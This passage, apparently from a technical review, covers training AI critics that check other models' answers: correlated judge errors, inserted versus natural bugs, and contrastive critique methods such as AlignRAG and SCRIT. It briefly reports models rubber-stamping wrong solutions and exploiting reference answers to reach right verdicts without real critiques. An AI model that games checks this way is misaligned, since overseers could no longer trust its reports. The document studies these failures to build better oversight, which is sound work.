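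The researchers then estimated what makes two models agree on errors. On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13.5. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. So two strong models from different companies can agree on errors more than two mediocre models that share a company or base architecture. This may be because strong models make few errors, mostly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

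Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what these overlaps do to a panel. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a critic does when it compares a claim with a document. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel carries as much information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

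independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered n to 1.93. Ambiguous sentences explain at most a small part of the overlap. The correct labels were majority votes of 100 people, so judges marked wrong might share a defensible reading, but n was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

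Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. Errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, though some configurations apparently differed only in their prompts, which would widen the gap. Together, the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In the PRIMEAPE comparison, judges from the same family agreed barely more often than unrelated judges did. Its five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict and the annotators disagreed.

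A critic from another family should therefore show less favouritism, but its mistakes may not be independent of the generator's. A developer can measure the overlap before training by having each candidate critic answer 200 questions that the generator got wrong, without seeing the generator's attempts, and counting how often it gives the same wrong answer. If one candidate does so on 110 questions and another on 70, the second is the better starting point, provided it is otherwise as capable. The studies above used judges without special training, and Kohli leaves open whether specialist fine-tuning would make their errors less alike.

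### When a weaker critic still helps

Since strong models share so many errors, a weaker critic might seem attractive. It will know less, but it may not need to solve the problem itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The much weaker Qwen3-1.7B criticised each answer, and Qwen3-8B then revised it. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, although the critic could solve only 40% of the problems alone.

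That gain is two problems, from 43 to 45, which could easily be chance. The experiment also has no condition in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique or criticises itself, so it cannot show that the weak critic was responsible. With a second pair, Phi-4-14B and Phi-4-mini, first-attempt accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. The researchers also reused one critique across several answers, choosing one that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. With four attempts per question, at least one answer was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.3% without any critique. Since even a critique chosen because it had done harm came with a nine-point gain, much of the benefit probably comes from having a second try.

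Bad critiques did lower the success rate on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. At least one of four attempts was correct 74.8% of the time without critiques, 77.3% with ordinary critiques and 68.2% with a harmful one. A weak critic can help by pointing to something worth rechecking, such as a missing condition, but only if the generator can ignore bad advice.

The evidence for small critics is better when the critic is given the relevant facts. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Critic-4B to detect when an answer misquotes a table or leaves out a row. Three larger generators rewrote each part of an answer until the critic accepted it, with a limit of eight tries. The generators' accuracy rose by 0.3 to 6.9 points across all nine combinations of generator and test. The critic had to compare the answer with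 the table but, as with the library question, did not need to know the subject.

### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

Once the developer has chosen a base model, the critic needs wrong answers to learn from. A weak generator easily produces many, but *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows why they are a poor substitute for a strong generator's errors.

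The researchers had each of 15 models check answers from all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Each model answered each question 64 times, and the checkers read eight of those answers, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the answer key. To compare generators fairly, the researchers calculated detection rates only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

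In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. Some of the drop may be due to leniency toward a model from the same family. Leniency cannot explain all of it, because detection rates fell as generators improved for nearly every checker and in all three subjects.

Weak generators tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues first noticed this in individual solutions, then had a separate model look for surface errors in a large sample. Such errors became less frequent as the generators became more capable.

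In the library case, a weak generator might write, "The library stayed open throughout. It reopened in June 2020." A critic can reject this as contradictory without reading either document. A stronger generator might write, "The library closed in March 2019 and reopened in June 2020, so it was shut for 15 months." This answer is consistent and its arithmetic is right, but only the reading room reopened in June 2020. The critic has to check Document 2 to find the error. A critic trained mostly on the first kind of answer can score well by looking for contradictions and never learn to check the source.

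The same experiment found that checkers also accepted more of the *correct* answers from strong generators. One would expect checkers to accept more right and wrong answers alike if they rely partly on how competent an answer looks. Results on a weak generator therefore make a critic look better at finding errors than it would be with a strong one. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points, largely because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove.

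### How much the critic's own ability matters

A larger base model generally makes a better critic, but the benefit depends on how hard the question is. Zhou and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by the average share of correct answers across their 15 models. They scored checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers the checker passes, so guessing scores 50%.

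On medium problems, which the models solved 40–50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's problem-solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On easy problems, solved 80–90% of the time, it rose steadily until the checker could solve about 90% of them, and then much faster. On hard problems, solved 10–30% of the time, ability made little difference. Balanced accuracy on these levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and stayed flat in the other two subjects, and the checkers did worse than guessing on hard language-reasoning problems.

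The researchers found that part of the trouble comes from checkers often working out their own solution and comparing the answer with it. On hard problems that solution is frequently wrong, so the checker rejects a correct answer that disagrees with it. Of the written checks that rejected correct answers on hard problems, 39.1% contained such a solving mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of unreliable checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the false alarm rate in the same experiment was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

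Detection rates, by contrast, showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. A developer can therefore use hard questions with correct answers to teach the critic not to raise false alarms, and separately use wrong answers from strong generators to teach it not to miss errors. A larger critic is most worth paying for on questions of medium difficulty. With strong generators or very hard questions, GPT-4o was little better as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

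### Natural, inserted and synthetic errors

Wrong answers from strong generators are scarce, and somebody has to identify them. An alternative is to insert errors into good answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticised computer code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. This method, which OpenAI called tampering, gave every training example a known error with a known location and explanation, even where a reviewer would probably have missed the bug.

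People may insert different bugs from the ones models make, so the researchers also tested the critics on code with naturally occurring errors, where people preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. Some of what the critics learned from inserted bugs evidently carried over to natural ones. As with Shepherd, though, the result measures preference and gives little information about which natural errors the critics still missed.

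Replacing the contractors with a program makes inserted errors cheaper still. Yang, Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by training a second critic, Critic-4B-Synthetic. For Critic-4B itself, they collected natural errors from Qwen3-8B's answers to questions about Wikipedia tables. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the errors, giving 2,000 examples for fine-tuning and 5,712 for reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of faulty and sound passages. For the synthetic version, a program created mismatches between correct answers and their tables by four rules:

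- swap a value for one from the same column but another row
- swap a value for one from the same row but another column
- delete the row that the answer relied on from the table
- remove one item from the answer's list of rows

The program kept a mismatch only if Qwen3-8B's final answer changed when it worked through the altered material again.

The test set contained 3,600 natural passages, half of them with errors, from three generators and three question sets. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Critic-4B scored 78.2%, and the same model without training scored 69.5%. The untrained model did little better than a critic that flags every passage, which would score 66.7%, with 50% precision and a 100% detection rate. The synthetic critic improved most on passages from the generator or the question set used in training. It did worse than the untrained model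 on financial tables and on answers by Llama 4 Scout.

The researchers suggest that the synthetic critic learned peculiarities of the inserted errors. This is plausible because natural errors vary more than errors inserted using four rules. In one of the researchers' examples, Qwen3-8B skipped the sixteenth row of a 20-row table and skipped it again each time it recounted. In another, a generator read a country's seven gold medals as silver because the number had asterisks around it.

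The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of natural errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled both the natural training errors and the test set, and for the test set it could see the correct final answers. Critic-4B could have gained a few points by learning that model's labelling habits, which it would not learn from the four rules. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the test labels and judged 92.7% of them correct on average, which limits how large this effect could be.

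Natural errors have a drawback too, since a training set can include only those that the labeller notices. In the medal example, Sonnet caught the mistake only when it had the reference answer. Without reference answers, a collection of natural errors will have too few of the convincing ones that a critic most needs to see, and some of them will be labelled as correct answers. Inserted errors don't have this problem, so they are most useful as a supplement, for the kinds of error that labellers tend to miss.

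### A worked data plan

Suppose a developer wants a critic for answers based on documents and has 3,000 questions with reference answers. The exact proportions in this invented plan are a judgement, not a result from any of the studies above.

The developer first sets aside 600 questions for testing. Four generators each answer the other 2,400 questions eight times. A is weak, B is average, and C and D are strong models from different companies. A fifth model, E, is at least as strong as C and D and contributes nothing to training. The developer chooses the critic's base model from a sixth company after running the overlap test described above. The model that writes the critic's training critiques is not a known teacher of any of the generators.

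| Generator | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A (weak) | 500 | 500 |
| B (average) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C (strong) | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| D (strong) | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Most of the wrong answers come from C and D because their errors are the ones critics miss. These errors are also the slowest to collect. If C is wrong 10% of the time, its 19,200 answers contain about 1,920 errors, but many repeat the same mistake on the same question. Keeping at most two per question might leave about 1,250. A small number of A's errors are worth including because the critic should also catch obvious ones.

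Half of *each generator's* answers are correct. If A supplied most of the wrong answers and C most of the correct ones, the critic could score well by recognising C's style, and would then miss C's errors. Where possible, the correct and wrong answers should also be to the same questions. Otherwise the critic might learn to flag any answer to a hard question, which untrained critics already tend to do. These pairs also let a model write critiques by comparing a wrong answer with a right one.

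A labelling model marks the answers using the reference answers, and people check a sample from each generator separately, because labels for C and D are the most likely to be wrong. If some kinds of error are rare, such as leaving out one of several documents, the developer can insert a few hundred of them. The developer keeps these out of the test set and tags them in the training data, then trains with and without them to see whether they help the critic find natural errors.

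For the test, all five generators answer each of the 600 reserved questions four times. If E is wrong 10% of the time, its 2,400 answers will include 240 errors. A measured detection rate of 60% on those errors would have a margin of error of about six points either way, or somewhat more because some questions will produce several errors.

Suppose the critic detects 60% of C's and D's errors on the reserved questions but only 35% of E's. It may have learned to recognize habits particular to C and D, or E's errors may simply be harder to detect. An outside critic that trained on none of these generators can help distinguish these explanations. If its detection rate is also about 25 points lower on E, E's errors are probably harder for critics in general, and the developer needs a stronger critic or better evidence for it to check against. If its rate is only five points lower, the developer's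 critic has learned too much about C and D and needs to be trained on a wider range of strong generators.

The result applies only to the version of E that the developer tested. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker on the current model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because the checker's error rates can change as the model improves. When a new generator replaces E, the developer should therefore collect a fresh set of the new generator's errors before relying on the old detection rate.

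## Writing critiques by contrasting a stronger answer with a weaker one

Each training example pairs an answer labelled wrong with a critique that locates and explains the error. A developer with thousands of answers needs a model to write these critiques. If that model sees only the wrong answer, it will often approve it, as untrained critics tend to, and a critic trained on its output will learn to do the same. Contrastive critique synthesis also gives the model a better answer to the same question, so it can look for points where the two answers disagree and explain what the worse one got wrong.

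The better answer can come from a stronger model, as in AlignRAG, or be any solution that reaches the known correct result, as in SCRIT. Both methods leave the better answer out of the critic's input during training, because the critic won't have one when it checks real answers.

### How AlignRAG builds a training critique

Wei and colleagues designed AlignRAG for answers based on retrieved documents, and published it at the 2025 NeurIPS conference under the title *Retrieval is Not Enough*. They wanted to correct what they call reasoning misalignment, where a model has the relevant documents but its reasoning departs from them. The procedure for one training example is:

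1. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, writes a weak answer from a question and a set of documents.
2. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 16 times as many parameters, writes a strong answer from the same question and documents.
3. A model reads both answers and writes a critique of the weak one.
4. A further prompt turns the critique into constructive advice on how to improve the answer.
5. The program stores the question, documents, answers and advice together.

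Both models receive the same documents, so the strong answer can't be better because a search found better sources. Any difference has to come from how the models used the documents or from what they learned in training.

The answers in AlignRAG include their reasoning, and the prompt for writing that reasoning contains the known correct answer. An answer can therefore reach the right conclusion and still misreport the documents. Suppose the question is where the Great Fire of London started, and the known answer is a bakery on Pudding Lane. According to Document 1, the fire began in Thomas Farriner's bakery on Pudding Lane on 2 September 1666. According to Document 2, a French watchmaker named Robert Hubert confessed to starting the fire and was hanged, but he had arrived in London two days after it began. The answers and critiques in this example are invented.

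The weak answer is, "The fire started in a bakery on Pudding Lane. Document 2 shows that Robert Hubert set it." The strong answer is, "The fire started in Thomas Farriner's bakery on Pudding Lane. Robert Hubert confessed to setting it, but he reached London two days too late."

A model that reads the weak answer alone could easily accept it, because the location is right, Document 2 does mention Hubert, and Hubert did confess. Comparing it with the strong answer makes the problem much easier to find. Both answers name the bakery but disagree about Hubert, so the critique writer only needs to check what Document 2 contains about him. It might write, "The answer treats Hubert's confession as proof. According to Document 2, he arrived two days after the fire began, so he could not have set it." Rewritten as advice, the critique becomes, "Keep the location. Remove the claim that Hubert set the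 fire, and check a confession against the dates in the same document."

During training, the critic receives the question, the two documents and the weak answer, and must produce the advice without seeing the comparison that led to it. The advice depends on a date in Document 2, so the critic can learn to produce it by reading Document 2 more carefully. Over many examples, it should learn which kinds of claim to check and where the evidence usually is. The critic also learns to produce the strong answer, so AlignRAG trains it partly to answer the question.

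### Why this might reduce self-preference

Wei and colleagues respond to the circularity argument by giving the critique writer a strong answer to compare with the weak one. Even if the writer has wrongly learned that Hubert was guilty, its critique then describes a difference between the two texts instead of its own judgment of one.

This argument applies most directly to the model that writes the training critiques. The finished critic again reads a single answer without a comparison, so it will be fairer only if training has taught it to rely more on the documents and less on its prior beliefs. The strong answers used for comparison are also less independent of the critic than they seem, since both come from Llama models.

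### What the contrast adds

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Wei and colleagues tested several critics with the same generator, Qwen2.5-7B. The generator answered each question, read the critic's feedback and revised its answer. The scores are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Critic | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | |
| Untrained Llama | 47.3 | 2.7 |
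| Llama trained on critiques of weak answers alone | 49.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama trained on contrastive critiques | 52.9 | 3.3 |

The full method adds 8.3 points, of which 3.3 come from showing the critique writer a strong answer. This is the best direct evidence for contrastive critiques, because the critics in the last two rows were both trained, one with the contrast and one without. But the strong answer also adds information, since Llama-3.1-8B has more knowledge than Qwen2.5-0.5B and is given the known answer in its prompt. A critique writer given only the known answer, without a second piece of reasoning, might achieve some of the same gain. Testing this would show how much the comparison itself contributes.

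The scores also count correct final answers, not self-preference. Feedback can raise them by pointing out more errors, regardless of their source, or by containing a better answer for the generator to copy, which could well happen when the critic has learned to write strong answers. To show that contrastive training reduces self-preference, the researchers would need to run the matched miss-rate test on the critic before and after training.

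### Untrained Llama helps Qwen more than it helps Llama

The results for the untrained critic don't clearly provide that missing evidence, because either self-preference or a difference in knowledge would produce them. Feedback from untrained Llama raised the average score by only 0.7 points with a Llama generator, but by 2.7 and 2.1 points with the two Qwen generators. If self-preference were the cause, Llama would be missing errors in its own answers and catching them in Qwen's. If the cause were a difference in knowledge, Llama's feedback would add no new information for a Llama generator but might add some for Qwen.

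Wei and colleagues also measured how much the Qwen models gained from their own feedback, and those results weaken both explanations:

| Generator | Gain from its own feedback | Gain from untrained Llama's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.7 | 0.7 (the same test) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 2.2 | 2.7 |
| The other Qwen generator | about 1.7 | 2.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained about 2.2 points from its own feedback. Switching to Llama's feedback added only another half a point for that model and about 0.4 points for the other Qwen generator. So most of the difference between Llama and Qwen appears even when each model criticises its own answers. The Qwen models may have had more fixable errors in their first answers or been better at revising.

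The remaining half a point could come from self-preference, from Llama's different knowledge, or from Llama being a slightly better critic. Testing a Qwen critic on the Llama generator would help separate these explanations. If Qwen2.5-7B's feedback added only 0.2 points there, Llama would be the better critic by half a point for both generators, and there would be no sign of an advantage for outside critics. If it added 1.2 points, each generator would gain half a point more from the other model's feedback than from its own. That would show an advantage for outside critics, but not whether it came from avoiding self-preference or from having different knowledge.

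### A small trained critic against a large untrained one

According to the abstract of *Retrieval is Not Enough*, AlignRAG's 8-billion-parameter critic outperforms a standard 72-billion-parameter critic by 2.2%. Running the smaller critic would also cost far less.

Most of the advantage comes from two benchmarks, HotpotQA and SQuAD. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from more than one document. People wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a particular Wikipedia passage, so a model often needs that passage to answer them. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, the small critic led by 6.0 points on SQuAD, which alone contributes about 0.9 points to its lead in an average over seven benchmarks. The two critics were much closer on the other benchmarks.

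Contrastive training may mainly teach a critic to use documents. That could explain why the lead is concentrated on these two benchmarks, since a large model's general knowledge helps less when the answer depends on a specific passage. Developers whose questions resemble the other benchmarks should expect a smaller benefit. The critics compared also differ in both size and training. The comparison shows that training can make up for a large difference in size on some tasks, but a 72-billion-parameter critic with the same training might do better.

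### A less favourable test by other researchers

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRITIC-R1*, included AlignRAG as a baseline when they tested their own critic. They compared it with Search-R1, a question-answering system that learned through reinforcement learning to search for documents as it reasons. AlignRAG was less accurate on all five benchmarks than Search-R1 without any critic:

| Measure and system | NQ | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | ASQA | PopQA |
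|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Search-R1 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 66.1 |
| Accuracy, AlignRAG | 35.4 | 43.6 | 41.2 | 34.2 | 47.3 |
| Word overlap, Search-R1 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 74.9 | 46.2 | 50.1 |
| Word overlap, AlignRAG | 49.7 | 47.1 | 71.1 | 31.8 | 41.9 |

A language model judged accuracy, while word overlap measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The two measures conflict on TriviaQA, where AlignRAG's overlap was only 3.8 points lower than Search-R1's but its accuracy was 33.8 points lower. TriviaQA answers are mostly short names and facts, so systems with similar overlap should have similar accuracy. Self-Refine shows a similar mismatch there, with an overlap of 74.3 and an accuracy of 54.2. The accuracy judge may have received these systems' answers in a different form from the text used to measure overlap. Until someone explains the mismatch, the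 accuracy figures are weak evidence that AlignRAG does harm. However, Search-R1 scored much higher on both measures on ASQA and PopQA, so the test doesn't support the idea that AlignRAG's gains carry over to any system.

Xiao and colleagues say existing critics flag correct answers too often, which leads the generator to change them. Their own untrained critic shows the problem. When Search-R1 revised its answers using that critic's feedback, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 46.8% on HotpotQA and from 51.6% to 48.4% on NQ. The 2.7-point gain Qwen2.5-7B got from untrained Llama therefore depends on both the generator and the critic, and an untrained critic can make another system's answers worse.

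### Contrasting with a solution known to be right

AlignRAG takes its strong answer from a model that is stronger on average, so a particular answer may not be better. Developers of the most capable models also have no stronger model to use. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, addressed both problems for mathematics and science with SCRIT (self-evolving critic). Qwen2.5-72B writes the training critiques and then learns from them. Instead of a stronger model, it relies on a reference solution that reaches the known correct answer.

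Tang and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-72B to criticise solutions directly. It often did what they call rubber-stamping, which means approving incorrect steps without understanding the mathematics. An invented example shows how this can happen. A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The wrong solution has two steps:

1. 20% of £80 is £16.
2. The original price was £80 + £16 = £96.

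The arithmetic in both steps is correct, so a critic that only checks the calculations will approve the solution. The mistake is that step 1 takes 20% of the sale price instead of the original price. A reference solution would start from the fact that £80 is 80% of the original price, which makes the original price £100. Given this reference, the critic can see that the discount has to apply to the unknown original price, and can find the error in step 1.

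SCRIT's prompt makes the model work through the comparison in four stages:

1. It analyses the reference solution, noting the main concepts, the important steps and likely mistakes. For the jacket, it would note that the percentage refers to the original price.
2. It checks the other solution step by step and stops at the first error, here step 1.
3. It gives a verdict and the number of the first faulty step.
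4. It writes a correction, keeping everything before the error and redoing the rest.

In the first stage, the model extracts the concepts underlying a problem before it judges anything. Tang and colleagues reason that correct solutions share these concepts even when their steps differ. One person might solve the jacket problem with an equation and another by dividing £80 into four equal parts of £20 and adding a fifth. A critic that only looked for differences would flag the second method.

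The training data also includes critiques of correct solutions. The program pairs each wrong solution with a randomly chosen correct one as the reference, and each correct solution with a different correct one. In the second case, the model has to compare two valid solutions and conclude that neither contains an error, which gives the critic practice in accepting answers that differ from its preferred method.

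### Checking the correction

The model can use the reference solution to cheat. In the jacket example, it could approve both steps and then reject the final answer only because £96 doesn't match the reference's £100. The verdict would be right, but the critique wouldn't show how to find the mistake. Tang and colleagues saw this happen and added a check on the correction to filter out such critiques.

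The same model then checks the whole correction against the problem, this time without the reference, and the program keeps the critique only if the model finds no errors. A critique that approved both steps of the jacket solution would leave nothing to redo, so the correction would either end at £96 again or jump to £100 without a reason. A critique that identified the error in step 1 would lead to a correction that follows logically at every step.

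A weakness of this check is that it relies on direct criticism, the method that produced the rubber-stamping. Its formula uses only the model's verdict on the correction, so a wrong correction can pass if the model approves it. A program could also compare the correction's final answer with the known answer, which would take very little computation. That would catch some wrong corrections, but not those that state the right answer without deriving it.

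Even so, the check removed about half of the data. Tang and colleagues started with 452,000 problems with known answers and collected one solution per problem from each of seven models, ranging from small mathematics models to large general ones. They kept problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and capped the number of solutions from each model. This left 665,000 solutions, half of them correct. After the model wrote and checked its critiques, 342,000 (51.4%) remained.

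The check passed 91.8% of critiques on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 27.1% on harder olympiad problems. To get 1,000 passing critiques of each kind, a developer would need about 1,090 school solutions and 3,690 olympiad solutions. Without extra sampling of harder problems, the critic trains mostly on problems where errors are easier to explain. The pass rate hardly depended on which model had written the solution, ranging from 48.9% to 57.4%.

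Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on 170,000 of these examples, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They trained it to produce the step-by-step critique, the verdict and the correction from only the problem and the solution to be judged.

### What SCRIT improved

In the main test, the critic read a solution and wrote a corrected one, and its score was the share of corrected solutions that were right. The averages cover eight sets of mathematics and science questions. For comparison, Tang and colleagues included o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

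| Solutions to correct | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Equal mix of correct and incorrect | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

The critic improved most where every solution was wrong and least on its own solutions, partly because it had less room to improve on its own. Room to improve doesn't explain the whole difference, because training closed 87% of the gap to o1-mini on incorrect solutions, 55% on the mixture and only 29% on Qwen2.5-72B's own solutions.

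This is what one would expect if a model can't easily learn to see its own mistakes by training on its own critiques. The critic also had no direct practice on its own errors, because none of the seven models that supplied the training solutions was Qwen2.5-72B. A simpler possibility is that the critic became more willing to flag errors. That would raise its score on a set where every solution is wrong, but it would lose some of that gain on a set that also includes correct solutions, because it would wrongly flag some of them. The scores for corrected solutions combine these effects, so telling them apart would require separate detection and false alarm rates.

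The averages also depend heavily on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions on which the score for the mixture rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. Excluding it reduces the average gain from 4.4 points to 1.8 on the mixture, and to about 0.2 on the model's own solutions. Scores for the mixture fell slightly on three of the other seven sets. Scores on deliberately incorrect solutions improved more consistently, rising by at least five points on all eight sets.

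A second test required the critic to correct the solution and also identify the first faulty step, which humans had labeled. The score was the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on incorrect solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that flagged everything would score zero. The average score rose from 37.8% to 45.0%, which is stronger evidence that the critic learned to find errors rather than simply reject more solutions. The score rose by 7.0 to 11.3 points on the four sets in ProcessBench, which range from school to olympiad mathematics, but by only 0.9 points on PRM800K, another mathematics set. o1-mini still scored much higher, at 58.9%.

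Tang and colleagues also trained critics on two other kinds of data. In one, Qwen2.5-72B criticised solutions without a reference. In the other, it inserted an error into a correct solution, much as OpenAI's contractors had done by hand for CriticGPT, and then criticised the result. Neither worked as well as the contrastive critiques. This agrees with AlignRAG's ablation, although the subjects and models are different, and together the two studies make a reasonable case that a model writes better critiques when it is given a good answer. SCRIT's gains at 72 billion parameters also suggest that a larger model still benefits from contrastive training. AlignRAG could not show this because it compared a small trained critic with a large untrained one.

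### Which contrast to use

SCRIT needs questions whose final answers a program or model can check reliably. Mathematics is the clearest case, but many questions about documents also qualify. In the library example, the reference answer could be "the reading room in June 2020 and the rest in January 2021". With references like this, it makes sense to select the better answer by whether it is correct instead of by which model wrote it, because a small model's correct answer is better to compare against than a large model's wrong one. The developer also no longer needs a stronger model than the generator, as long as some model answers each question correctly at least once.

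Summaries, advice and explanations often have no single correct answer to check against. A strong model's answer may then be the best comparison available, and the training critique depends on the assumption that this answer is better than the weaker model's. A wider gap between the two models makes that assumption safer, but it also makes the weaker model's errors more obvious and less like those of a strong generator.

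A developer can also combine the two methods for questions about documents. The data plan in the previous section already pairs many wrong answers with correct ones to the same questions. For a wrong answer from strong generator C, the critique writer could receive a correct answer from D along with the documents. The developer would then ask a model to revise C's answer using only the critique and the documents, and keep the critique if the revision matched the reference answer. When an answer is already correct, the writer would compare it with another correct answer and explain why neither needs a change.

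If about half of the critiques pass the check, as in SCRIT, the plan's 8,000 answers will yield roughly 4,000 training examples. Before training, the developer should compare pass rates across generators and difficulty levels. If most critiques of C's and D's errors fail and most critiques of A's pass, the filter will have removed many of the errors the plan was meant to collect, and the developer will need to gather more answers from C and D.

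## What contrastive training data leaves out or gets wrong

A contrastive critique works only if the stronger answer is right and differs from the weaker answer where the weaker one is wrong. Each of these conditions fails on some questions, and filtering only partly fixes the resulting problems.

### Errors that both generators make

In a hypothetical example, a weak and a strong generator each answer 1,000 questions. The weak generator is wrong on 500 and the strong one on 200. Both are wrong on 150, and on 90 of those (60%) they give the same wrong answer, which is about the share that Kim and colleagues found on the HELM leaderboard.

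| Outcome | Questions | Do the answers disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 450 | No |
| Only the weak generator wrong | 350 | Yes |
| Only the strong generator wrong | 50 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | No |

The answers disagree on 460 questions. On the 90 questions where both answers share an error, the critique writer has nothing to contrast, so it will probably approve the weak answer. If the developer also treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right, 90 of the 540 agreed answers (17%) will enter the training data labelled correct and train the critic to accept them. These shared errors make up 18% of the weak generator's mistakes and 45% of the strong generator's.

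A critic with this problem catches errors that only the weak generator makes but misses errors that the strong generator also makes. To test for this, the developer can take the weak generator's wrong answers to held-out questions, sort them by whether the strong generator made the same error, and compare the critic's detection rates on the two groups. If the critic catches 70% of the unshared errors but only 30% of the shared ones, the shared errors may just be harder for any critic to detect. To see how much of the gap comes from difficulty, the developer can run the same test on a critic trained on neither generator's answers.

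The developer can find the 90 shared errors by checking against known answers, but still needs a correct solution to compare each one with. To get one, the developer can sample the strong generator again, try a third generator or use a solution written by a person. SCRIT takes its reference solution from any of seven generators, which makes a correct one easier to find, but Tang and colleagues still had to drop every problem that all seven got wrong.

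### When the stronger answer is wrong

The strong generator is right on 80% of all questions, but on only 76% (350 of 460) of those where the two answers disagree. In the other 110 pairs, the supposedly good answer is wrong. In 50 of these, the weak answer is right and the critique argues against it. In the other 60, both answers are wrong, and the critique may correctly reject the weak one but recommend the other. A critic trained on such pairs will sometimes lead a generator to abandon a correct answer because the critic has learned the strong generator's misconceptions. Checking a sample of disagreements against known answers before training will show how common the problem is.

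Filtering by known answers removes the 110 bad pairs and leaves 350 sound ones. The developer can also reverse the 50 pairs in which only the strong generator is wrong, using the weak generator's answer as the good one, for a total of 400. Filtering can't supply a good answer for the 150 questions that both generators got wrong, so the data will contain critiques of 70% of the weak generator's errors (350 of 500) but only 25% of the strong generator's (50 of 200).

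The filter also depends on how the program matches answers. In the library example, a program that only looks for "June 2020" would accept "The whole building reopened in June 2020." Xiao and colleagues criticise strict string matching for producing noisy labels in this kind of training.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Comparing an answer with a known answer checks its conclusion, not its reasoning. The model that writes AlignRAG's strong answers sees the known answer, so it can reach it without support from the documents. Wei and colleagues took 2,000 training questions from each of five datasets and deliberately gave 600 of them documents without the answer. For 200 of these, the documents came from searches on unrelated questions, and for the other 400, they were on the right topic. When no document fits, the model is prompted to explain the answer from its own knowledge.

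This could teach the critic to assert facts that it can't find in the documents. If Document 2 were missing from the library example, the strong answer would still give January 2021 as the date the rest of the building reopened, and the critic would learn to supply that date without evidence. A better target would be, "The documents do not show when the rest of the building reopened." To test a trained critic, the developer can remove the supporting document from some test questions and count how often the critic still offers a specific correction.

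The critique itself can also be wrong. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, had a small model compare mathematical solutions with reference solutions. They kept a critique only if its final true-or-false verdict was correct. People checked a sample of 30 surviving critiques and found about one in five inaccurate. With a sample this small, the true share could be between about 10% and 37%.

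Even the paper's example critique contains a mistake that a filter can't catch if it checks only the verdict. The problem is to find the smallest number of games between 16 football teams such that, among any three teams, at least two have played each other. The critique correctly rejects an answer of 65 and gives 56. But its first step states the condition backwards, in graph theory terms, as avoiding any three teams that have *all* played each other.

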